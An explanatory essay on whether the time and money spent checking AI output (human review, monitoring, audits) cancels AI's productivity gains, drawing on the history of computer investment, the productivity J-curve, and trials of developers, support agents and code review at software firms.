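# Whether the cost of oversight cancels the productivity gain from AI

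## What counts as oversight of AI, and how could its cost cancel the gain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can draft a report, a contract or a computer program in minutes. The drafts are often good, but some contain mistakes that look as plausible as the rest, so anyone responsible for the result needs a way to catch them. This work, broadly called oversight, takes time and money, and researchers disagree about how much of AI's productivity gain it cancels.

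In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives the example of an analyst who has to write a one-page brief using figures from three companues' financial filings. The job takes ninety minutes by hand, but an AI model can produce a draft almost immediately. Lijo imagines two analysts who differ in how long they spend checking that draft. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and sends it off after six minutes, with both errors still in it. Lijo describes the 28 minutes saved as borrowed time, and how much has to be repaid depends on who finds the errors.

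### What oversight includes

Oversight covers everything people do, with or without software, to find, prevent or correct harmful or wrong AI output. *Human review* means that a person checks a piece of AI work before anyone uses it, as in the analyst's comparison with the filings. *Monitoring* means that people or software continuously watch a system's actions or output while it runs. An *audit* is a periodic examination of a system, its records or a sample of its output, often by someone independent.

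A hospital might need several kinds of oversight for one tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects its reports on individual patients, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual change in how well the system works), and a senior radiologist audits decisions. The paper's definition also requires oversight to be deliberate, meaning that the organisation has given somebody the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count. This matters for costs because the organisation has to pay the person it assigns.

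*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play around running AI systems, defines "human oversight" more narrowly, as the role of someone who stands outside the normal chain of decisions, watches, and can step in. A person who must approve every output is part of that chain and so isn't an overseer in that role. This may well be a sensible reading of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. But it would be a poor rule for measuring the cost of oversight, because it would leave out the careful analyst's 28 minutes.

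The line between monitoring and audit is also blurry. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any type of measurement of a system in use as monitoring. Participants at the workshops behind the report asked what separates monitoring from an audit. Timing is probably the most practical test, because monitoring runs all the time while an audit has a start and an end and produces a verdict.

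### Who pays

The employer normally pays for the staff hours that human review takes. If the user skips the review, someone who receives the work often has to do it instead. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues among the people who have to check, correct or reject AI work that its sender did not verify. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, whose emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court contained fabricated citations. The opposing lawyers found them, presumably at their own client's expense.

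Nobody has settled who should pay for monitoring. The developer of a model knows how it works but often can't see what customers do with it, while customers know how they use the model but often don't know how it works. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe pointed out that a vendor has little incentive to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay extra for them. They also said that some organisations may skip monitoring because of the expense, which includes computing power and experts who are hard to hire.

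The company being audited usually pays for the audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The organisations that assess such companies today are funded by philanthropy and by fees from the companies themselves. An auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to go easy on the client, and Brundage and colleagues think this is what went wrong in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. That would change who pays without reducing the cost, which rises with the certainty people want from the audit.

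### From gross saving to net saving

Some of these costs are fixed, meaning a firm pays them once or yearly, whatever its volume of work. Reviewer training is mostly a fixed cost, and so is an annual audit. Running costs rise with each piece of AI work. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 a year on monitoring software and an audit. That comes to $60 a brief if it produces 1,000 briefs a year, and 60 cents if it produces 100,000. The careful analyst still spends 28 minutes per brief at either volume. So fixed costs that are minor for a large firm can make a small one lose money, but growth doesn't help a firm whose problem is the time each review takes.

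Monitoring software costs money to install and then uses computing power on every action it watches. Long tasks by AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own) are especially expensive to monitor. Some of the cost may be indirect. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to deploy slightly weaker models, or pay more to run them, so that people can still monitor what agents do.

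*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) adds up the costs of automated tests, human review, security checks and rework for AI-written software, then divides the total by the cost of generating the code. A high ratio can mean that the task is risky enough to justify the expense, that the model is weak, or that the review team is overloaded. The ratio also rises when generating code gets cheaper, even if spending on checks stays the same. It's useful for finding out where the money goes, but to find out whether AI saves money, a firm has to compare the whole cost of the work with AI to the whole cost without it.

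*Gross saving* is what AI saves before counting oversight. *Net saving* is what remains after subtracting oversight, repairs and losses from escaped errors, which are errors that oversight misses and that reach use. In Lijo's example, writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes and getting an AI draft and reading it once takes 6, so the gross saving is 84 minutes. The careful analyst spends a third of this, 28 minutes, on checking and fixing, and keeps 56. The careless analyst keeps 84 minutes minus the time a colleague needs to sort out the two wrong figures. Skipping the check was the better choice if that takes ten minutes, but not if it takes an hour. If it takes more than 84 minutes, the careless analyst would have done better to write the brief by hand.

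Measuring the analyst's own time captures none of this. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes the point for whole organisations, using a model in which AI shortens the time to a first version but some errors survive review and create correction work later. Statistics based on the average time saved per task will then count work as eliminated when it has only moved to someone else.

The sums above are unfair to AI because they assume that a brief written by hand has no mistakes. Staff make mistakes too, and many organisations checked their work long before they had any AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, is an extreme case. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact Based Information* (2019) explains that the team behind a report links every sentence of the draft to its evidence. An analyst who did not work on the report then checks the links and accepts or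 rejects each sentence. GAO also runs in-house quality reviews every year, and a team of international auditors visits every three years.

If a GAO team drafted its next report with AI, all of that checking would continue, but only any additional checking would count as a cost of AI. For example, the independent analyst might need longer because more sentences had bad evidence behind them. A legal duty that applies only to AI, such as the human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, is entirely an extra cost unless the firm already had someone doing the job.

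This subtraction is harder than it sounds, because someone who writes a brief by hand does much of the checking while reading the filings, and that checking never shows up on a timesheet. With an AI draft, reading the filings becomes a separate task, and the time it takes is visible. Errors need the same subtraction. Lijo would have an independent auditor examine finished briefs from both methods, without knowing which method produced each, and count against AI only the errors beyond those found in the handwritten briefs. If the AI-assisted briefs have fewer errors, the difference would count in AI's favor.

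### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The claim that oversight cancels the gain has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that safe use of AI costs more than it saves, so a firm that checks properly would be better off without AI. The weak form is that safe use still produces a net gain, but a smaller one than unchecked use.

Frey's Social Europe article calls the burden a "verification tax". On this account, net productivity is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft is trustworthy, and checking offsets the saving partly or, in some cases, entirely. Checking can be so expensive partly because the checker still needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. The strong form applies once checking offsets the entire saving. For the weak form, a partial offset is not enough, because everything a firm does has costs; the firm must also be able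 to keep more money by no longer checking.

The strong form fails for the analyst's brief, because careful use still saves 56 minutes. Whether the weak form holds depends on how much time the two wrong figures waste, and in particular how much of the firm's time. Suppose they cause two hours of trouble for a client who never traces it back to the brief. Counting everyone's time, not checking was a mistake, because it saved 84 minutes and lost 120. But the firm lost none of those 120 minutes, so it saved 84 minutes instead of the 56 it would have saved by checking.

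The weak form is enough to create pressure to cut oversight, even though the strong form sounds worse. Once managers have adopted AI, they still have to decide how much checking to pay for. As long as less checking looks cheaper, they have a reason to trim it in every budget round.

Competition makes this worse. The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, whose work Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*, argue that AI makes output cheap while the human capacity to judge it stays scarce. Firms under competitive pressure then have a motive to deploy systems before people have fully checked them. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that if only some AI developers undergo audits, the responsible ones will bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

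Under the strong form, firms that can't afford to check AI may use it unchecked rather than avoid it, so the outcome isn't necessarily safe. The temptation to skip checking is greater than under the weak form if unchecked use looks profitable and checked use looks like a loss.

### What a firm can do when oversight is expensive

A firm has four choices. It can do without AI for the task, pay for the oversight, find cheaper checks, or check less.

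The choice between paying for oversight and doing without it depends largely on how the cost of checking compares with the cost of producing. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, gives the example of extracting fixed fields, such as fees, from a document. Checking a field costs so much less than finding it that AI saves money even if a person reviews every item. In work that consists mostly of judgement, the checker more or less has to make the decision again, so a firm that insists on full review gains nothing from the draft. Much office work presumably lies in between, and there a firm has to calculate whether AI saves more than the review costs.

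Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes slightly different options. A firm can limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or deliberately choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The last option accepts extra errors to keep the reviewer attentive, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of those errors the reviewer catches.

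Cheaper checks and fewer checks are easy to confuse, because both appear in the accounts as lower spending on oversight. *Beyond Code Generation* gives a usable test, which is to hold reliability fixed and see whether the cost fell. A firm that halves its review budget has found a cheaper check if no more errors escape than before; otherwise, it is checking less.

Using one AI system to check another may or may not count as oversight. According to Murray, Catalini and co-authors call it a "tempting shortcut" because two systems that share assumptions can reinforce the same errors. A firm can only find out whether this is happening by having someone check some of the work the second system passed, which also costs money.

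## What did firms have to spend to profit from earlier computers?

Oversight is one of several expenses that come on top of the price of an AI system. Firms that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s also had to pay for more than the machines, mostly for software, training and reorganisation. National statistics showed little return for years, but it did come eventually. If oversight is the same kind of expense, firms that lose money on it today may be early in a long investment. Otherwise, the history of computers is a poor guide to what AI will cost.

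### Why computers seemed to pay so little

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the productivity paradox, and for some years it got worse. The economic historian Paul David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, about 2.25 percentage points slower than in 1950–1972.

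One explanation was that the statistics missed real improvements. Another was that computers were too small a part of the economy to have much effect. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews this second explanation along with several others. David thought computers would raise productivity, but only after firms had changed their equipment, skills and organisation to suit them, which would probably take decades.

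David based this on factories' switch from steam to electricity. Steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery around 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

A steam-powered factory ran its machines from heavy rotating shafts and belts. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how owners at first kept this arrangement and used an electric motor to turn each section of shafting. In the 1920s many firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, they could put up lighter, single-story buildings and place the machines in the order that material passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. Manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to inputs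 of capital and labor for about thirty years, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

The owners who waited may have been sensible, since their old plants still worked and scrapping them would have lost money. The boom also had causes other than the new layout. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper from about 1914–17. Mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% in a decade, and firms began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

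### What firms bought besides the machines

Economists use the term *complementary investment* for the spending on training, processes and reorganisation without which a new technology yields little. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. It also changed how it paid workers and let them schedule the machines. But the workers kept to an old rule against stopping a machine to change products, and made the new machines work much like the old ones. Management eventually set up the equipment at a new site with hand-picked young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black so that competitors couldn't look in.

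Competitors could buy similar machines, but they would still have to learn how to run them. MacroMed had paid heavily for that knowledge, and a normal balance sheet wouldn't list it as an asset.

Brynjolfsson and Yang (1997), in *The Intangible Costs and Benefits of Computer Investments*, used share prices to estimate how large such hidden assets were. Suppose a firm owns nothing except $1 million of delivery vans. Anyone could buy the same vans and compete, so investors should value the firm at about $1 million. A second firm owns $1 million of computers and has spent another $9 million teaching its staff to use them and redesigning its work around them. Accountants treat most of that $9 million as a current expense, so the books show only $1 million of assets. But a rival would have to spend $10 million to get the same working system. If investors understand this, they will value the firm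 at about $10 million, and the gap between its market value and book value is an estimate of the assets missing from the books.

Real firms own many things at once, so Brynjolfsson and Yang ran a regression, which estimates how much market value goes with each type of asset when the others stay the same:

$$V = \lambda_c K_c + \lambda_p K_p + \lambda_o K_o + \text{controls}$$

Here $V$ is the market value of a firm's shares and debt, and $K_c$, $K_p$ and $K_o$ are the dollar values of its computers, physical plant and other assets. The controls cover research, advertising, industry and year. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, a dollar of computers goes with a dollar of market value, and there are no unrecorded assets. A value above 1 suggests that the firm has built up assets its books leave out. The data covered 820 large American firms outside finance from 1987 to 1994, and the computer figures came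 from telephone surveys of about 25,000 sites.

A dollar of physical plant went with roughly a dollar of market value, as one would expect. A dollar of computers went with much more, although the amount depended heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Market value per dollar of computers |
|---|---|
| All firms and years together | $16.4 |
| Between different firms | $20.3 |
| Within the same firm over time, allowing for the year | $5.6 |
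| One-year changes | $2.9 |
| Seven-year changes | $7.8 |

Brynjolfsson and Yang summarise the figure as about ten dollars, which implies about nine dollars of hidden assets for each dollar of hardware. Those assets would also explain how computers could matter to the economy when they made up less than 1% of private fixed capital.

The ratio of 5.6 comes from the strictest of the comparisons across all years, which compares each firm only with itself and so removes the effect of anything permanent about the firm, such as unusually good managers. The ratio may be too low, since the method partly misses benefits that arrive late.

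Software explains at most three or four of the nine dollars, even on generous assumptions. Brynjolfsson and Yang attribute most of the rest to new business processes, organisation and strategy, though they inferred this by elimination and didn't observe the spending. Their explanation is plausible given the cost figures they cite from a survey of 51 large firms. A typical company-wide software package cost $3.2 million for the licence and $0.8 million for hardware. Setting it up and rolling it out cost another $16.8 million, mostly for consultants, staff time and training.

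### Could the ratio be an illusion?

The causation might run the other way, since successful firms have money they may spend on computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a study which found that factories with advanced technology were more productive, but that they had often been more productive even before installing it.

Brynjolfsson and Yang tested this by looking at timing. A firm's computer purchases predicted later rises in its market value, but rises in market value did not predict later purchases. This suggests that the purchases led to the rises, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out that managers bought computers because they already knew business was about to improve. *Beyond Computation* concludes that there is a fair amount of causation in both directions, which seems right.

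Investors may also have been wrong about what computers were worth. Brynjolfsson and Hitt reply that the data end before most of the late-1990s boom in technology shares and mainly cover large, established firms. The estimates were also lower in 1993–94 ($12) than in 1987–88 ($28), whereas a growing craze for computers would have raised them. But the difference between the two halves of the period wasn't statistically significant.

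However, when Brynjolfsson and Yang used a formula common in studies of research and development (R&D), the figure dropped to $2.3, and to $0.8 once they included R&D. They attribute the drop to an approximation in the formula that breaks down for firms with a lot of computers, and the figure rose back to about $20 when they left those firms out. Their explanation is reasonable, but a ratio that moves between one and twenty with the choice of formula is too unstable to base a budget on.

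Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) looked at output instead of share prices in 527 large American firms over the same years, and found a similar pattern over time. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output and productivity as one would expect from any investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times greater, probably because firms buy the machines first and then spend years reorganising around them. Part of the extra return therefore only pays for the reorganisation.

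These are averages, and many individual projects went badly. Brynjolfsson and Yang mention that a leading advocate of computer-based "re-engineering" estimated that up to 70% of such efforts failed. David, who was optimistic about computers, warned that firms can put years of work into arrangements that turn out to be dead ends.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this hidden investment distorts national statistics. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as the part of output growth that extra capital and labor don't explain:

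$$g_A = g_Y - s_K g_K - s_L g_L$$

The $g$ terms are the growth rates of productivity ($A$), output ($Y$), capital ($K$) and labor ($L$), and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are capital's and labor's shares of income. The formula mismeasures productivity growth when people spend working hours on something that statisticians don't count as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. One year, ten of them stop making goods and set up a new computer system. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million with the same staff, so productivity seems to drop by 10%, even though the ten have built an asset worth $1 million. The next year they return to their old jobs and the system brings in an extra $300,000. Measured output rises to $10.3 million, and productivity seems to rise by 14%. If the $300,000 only covers wear and an ordinary return on the asset, true productivity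 didn't change in either year. On a graph, the error in measured productivity growth first falls below zero and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

For a whole economy, the error (measured growth minus true growth) is

$$\Delta = -\eta\,(s_K g_K + s_L g_L) + (1-\eta)\,s_U g_U + g_{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the share of true output that consists of uncounted investment, $U$ is the stock of hidden assets and $s_U$ is the income those assets earn as a share of measured output. The part with the minus sign is growth in ordinary capital and labor that goes into making things nobody counts. The part with $U$ is usually positive, because hidden assets help to make goods that statisticians do count, and they credit the result to productivity. The last term is the growth of the counted share of output, so it is negative while firms are shifting effort into hidden investment. Early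 on, firms are building a lot and have few finished assets to use, so measured growth is too low. Later they have plenty, and measured growth is too high.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to computer hardware and software and estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Most of the difference came from software. They didn't have the firm-level data to make a new estimate of the hidden assets, so they assumed that each dollar of hardware or software corresponded to ten dollars of market value, in line with the earlier studies. The 15.9% is therefore not independent evidence for that ratio, and a lower ratio would give a smaller figure.

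The correction also does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Firms were already making large hidden investments before then, so corrected annual growth fell by 1.49 percentage points, more than the official fall of 1.23 points. In 2017, more than twenty years after firms began to invest heavily in software, the economy was still building up hidden assets faster than it was drawing on them. A J-curve is therefore compatible with a very long wait before the official figures catch up.

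There is less evidence for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that hidden AI investment could account for the whole shortfall in US growth in 2017 if it was 2.7 to 4.1 times measured corporate spending on AI. They thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when firms spent much less. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019), in *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. This pattern would appear early in a J-curve, but it would also appear if investors were too optimistic.

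US productivity growth in 2026 is respectable, but slower than the roughly 3% a year of the computer boom in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives growth of 2.1% for the year to the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rise of 3.6% in nonfarm business productivity for that quarter, with only 0.3% in manufacturing, but the full-year figure is more useful because quarterly growth varies a lot.

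These figures can't show what oversight costs, because measured productivity will stay flat for now whether employees spend the hours that AI saves on reading AI drafts or on building tests and training reviewers. The tests and training will raise productivity later, but there is no reason to expect that from reading drafts.

### Is oversight this kind of investment?

Some spending on AI oversight is a complementary investment, as MacroMed's new working habits were. Once a firm has written a set of test cases with known answers, it can run them on every new version of a model. Logs of past mistakes help reviewers know where to look, and a trained reviewer is useful for years. A firm could lose money on AI in its first year because of these investments and still profit overall.

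Such assets lose value over time, because reviewers leave and tests written for an older model may miss a newer one's mistakes. Tambe and colleagues found signs that the hidden assets firms build around information technology have been losing value faster as AI has spread.

Reading each output is a running cost. The careful analyst in Lijo's example spent 28 minutes checking and correcting a brief. Practice might speed this up a little. But the thousandth brief will still take about that long unless the model makes fewer mistakes or someone finds a quicker way to check, and neither happens just because time passes.

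Suppose a firm spends 500 hours on test cases and training, then produces 1,000 briefs a year. If checking each brief takes 28 minutes, the firm saves 56 minutes per brief compared with writing it by hand, or about 930 hours a year. It recovers the 500 hours in under seven months. If checking took 90 minutes, each brief would take six minutes longer than writing it by hand. The firm would never recover the 500 hours, and producing more briefs would increase the loss.

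Earlier computer systems had running costs too. The company-wide software package in Brynjolfsson and Yang's figures cost about $9.4 million a year to run, so after a little over two years a firm had spent more on running it than on starting it up. *Beyond Computation* also describes a system that let hospitals order supplies electronically from the wholesaler Baxter. It cost about $30 million to set up and $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year. At that rate it paid for itself within five years. If it had cost $15 million a year to run, it would never have paid for itself, however well Baxter had reorganised.

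The analogy with computers holds for AI only if using AI still saves money after firms pay to check each output, or if spending on tests and training can lower the cost of checking enough to produce a saving. For example, if a model almost never gets certain fields wrong in test cases, reviewers could spend less time on those fields.

### Why oversight doesn't cost ten times as much as AI

The nine dollars covered everything firms did to make use of computers, including software, new processes and changes of strategy, and Brynjolfsson and Yang didn't separate out spending on checking. They also compared hidden assets with the value of all the computers a firm owned at one time, whereas an AI subscription is a yearly payment. The ratio of nine or ten therefore doesn't mean that a firm paying $100,000 a year for AI should budget $900,000 or more for oversight.

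A more basic problem is that the ratio is based on what investors were willing to pay for the result, and investors pay for assets they expect to earn profits. Hours spent rereading a computer's output create no asset and reduce profits, which should lower the share price. If firms in 1990 had needed many clerks to check their computers' arithmetic, the estimated ratio would probably have been lower than ten. A high ratio suggests that firms' spending on computers created something valuable, but it doesn't measure how much they spent on checking.

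### Will checking make AI pay less than computers did?

In a 2026 Social Europe article, Frey argues that AI will do less for productivity than computers did, because earlier digital tools were largely free of the verification tax. Email and the web made information quicker to find and send, but the information was the same as what people would have found on a library shelf. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong input, but it didn't make up arithmetic. AI writes the text or code itself and sometimes makes things up. Frey expects this to matter more as AI agents start to move money and change code without waiting for approval, because their mistakes do more damage.

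He supports this with a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By this measure, US labor productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. But this is weak evidence for his explanation, since a J-curve would also begin with slow growth. In 1987 a reader of Solow could have used similar figures to conclude that computers would never pay off.

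The contrast with computers is also overstated. People had to check spreadsheets too, because a wrong formula can produce a plausible total. Frey accepts that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, as in standardised customer support. So the effect on the whole economy depends on how much work is like that, which he doesn't estimate.

Frey's remedy is largely a complementary investment. He wants firms to have records of where claims come from, audit trails and clear standards of diligence, and he expects regulators, insurers, courts and professions to take much longer to adapt than AI companies take to release a new model. This is much like David's account of electrification, in which factories had the motors for decades before they had the right buildings. It is a good argument that the gains will come late, but to show that they will also be small, Frey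 would need evidence that checking stays expensive after firms have made these investments. He may be right about work where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one, but we can't determine that from the history of computers.

The J-curve model assumes that firms build up hidden assets as they adopt a technology, but his article raises the possibility that adopting AI also depletes one. A law firm that lets AI write its first drafts has less reason to hire and train junior lawyers, and in ten years it may have fewer people able to check them. Until then, its accounts will show only the lower wage bill.

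## How much of the time saved does checking take in practice?

The best evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. Records from software companies cover many more workers, but other things usually changed at the same time as AI use. Surveys mostly show what workers believe. A complete study would count the time people spend reviewing and repairing AI output and the damage from errors they miss, but most studies count only part of this.

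### Experienced developers with early-2025 AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and two Anthropic models that were then among the best available.

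The trial estimated the change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Issues took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

On such a project, a colleague normally reviews a developer's finished change, submitted as a *pull request*, before merging it into the main code. METR counted the time developers spent checking AI output and making corrections the colleague asked for. It did not count the time the colleague spent reviewing, or any errors that surfaced after merging. Becker and colleagues think such errors were rare, because these projects have very high standards.

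In screen recordings of work on 44 issues, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and three quarters said they read every line of it. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand.

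If an issue takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, the 9% of time spent checking is about 11 minutes. Even if checking had taken no time, the issue would still have taken 108 minutes. On these figures, AI saved no time even before checking, so oversight had no gain to cancel. The 9% is probably too low, because it excludes testing and debugging, which the recordings categorized separately, and some of that was also checking AI code. But much of the lost time probably went to asking for drafts that turned out to be useless. That time was lost because the AI was unreliable, although a developer has to check the drafts to discover that they are useless.

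The result applies to developers who knew their code very well and were working on old projects with over a million lines. They lost more time on the kinds of issue they knew best, and some said AI helped when they had to use an unfamiliar tool. The AI models they used are also long out of date.

### How much slower were they?

Lijo used METR's published data to check the result. The 19% slowdown is correct for the typical issue, but total working hours rose by 24%. The two figures differ because times varied more with AI, and a few very slow issues add a lot to the total. For example, suppose two issues would each take an hour by hand, and with AI one takes 40 minutes and the other two hours. The average proportional change (the geometric mean) is a 15% slowdown, but the total rises by a third, from 120 minutes to 160. The total matters more to an employer who pays by the hour.

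Lijo also gets a 34% rise in total hours by leaving out METR's adjustment for difficulty. The 24% figure is fairer because the issues randomly assigned to AI happened to be ones developers had expected to take 9% longer on average. With only 16 developers, neither figure is precise. A more cautious method than METR's gives an interval for the 19% figure from just below zero to 42%.

The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Each issue was done once, with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Suppose two issues took 60 and 80 minutes without AI, and two similar ones took 70 and 90 with it. AI may have added ten minutes to each kind of issue, or it may have cut the longer kind from 80 minutes to 70 and stretched the shorter kind from 60 to 90. In the second case, it helped half the time. Lijo uses this reasoning to find that AI could have helped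 on as few as 3% of METR's issues or as many as 82%. Developers might have done better by using AI on only some issues, but the trial doesn't show which ones.

After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections for issues done with AI and 9.7 minutes for those done without it. These averages cover the 230 issues with a record of correction time, and the difference could be due to chance. Correction time is the closest thing to a count of the errors developers had missed before the review.

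### What happened with newer models?

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning developers' time by about 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part at all. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

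METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before. This is plausible, and turning down paid work to avoid coding by hand suggests that people find AI useful. But most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average, so wanting to use AI doesn't prove that it saves time. The second trial also doesn't report checking time separately, so it can't show whether review took a larger share of the time as the models improved.

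### Why checking was cheap in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a clear gain in a different kind of job. They studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. During 2020 and 2021, the agents' employer gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of two.

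The 15% gain is close to a net figure because it already accounts for the time agents spent reading and editing suggestions during the chat, and for any time that bad suggestions added to the conversation. The share of problems resolved rose slightly from 82%, though the rise could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. So on average, the agents did not gain speed by letting more mistakes through. The figure leaves out the price of the software and three hours of training per agent.

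Managers chose when each agent got the tool, so the main study was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change in output with that of agents who didn't yet have the tool. A small randomised pilot gave similar results.

Checking probably took little time because suggestions were short and the agent already had the customer's question in mind. Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions, no higher than the acceptance rate in METR's trial. But rejecting a suggested reply takes a few seconds, whereas METR's developers had to write a prompt, wait, and then read or test the code. Customers also did part of the checking, since someone who still can't log in will usually say so at once. And the tool made no suggestion when it had too little data about a situation.

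The most skilled agents got no increase in output, and their quality fell slightly. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found something similar in a large randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where the AI tool drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Chats became shorter and customers gave better ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, a fairly good measure of errors that agents missed, stayed about the same on average but rose for the best agents.

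The best agents used the tool less than others and were more sceptical of it, so too much trust probably does not explain their difficulty with it. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted these agents' routine. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used AI. This disruption would not show up in a record of time spent reviewing.

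Unlike support agents, many professionals don't find out quickly when an answer is wrong. Lijo reports the figures from a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with AI and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes, about 30% less, but only 60% got it right. Over a hundred such tasks, AI would save 1,150 minutes but produce about 24 extra wrong answers, so it saves time overall only if correcting each one takes less than about 47 minutes.

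Lijo also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with AI took two minutes longer per case but reasoned better. AI may have helped them even though it saved them no time.

### Reviewing code at software companies

Trials of individual workers leave out much of what happens to their output afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks that output at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

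The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers gained experience. The eventual gain was about 50%, according to an estimate that strictly adjusts for company-wide trends. There was almost no gain in old code, which is consistent with METR's first trial.

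Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the pull requests were larger. Software soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The study did not measure reviewers' hours. If those hours stayed the same, reviewers spent about half as long on each pull request as before.

Even with less human attention to review, the company did not have to undo changes more often, and fixes after merging stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost attention, or much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. More errors may also have escaped but been too subtle to surface by April 2026. He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favorable case, since it put no limit on spending for AI tools and encouraged people to experiment.

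Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) gives a much worse picture. Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering work, and it analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers. For each team it compared the two quarters with the least AI use with the two that had the most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
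| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
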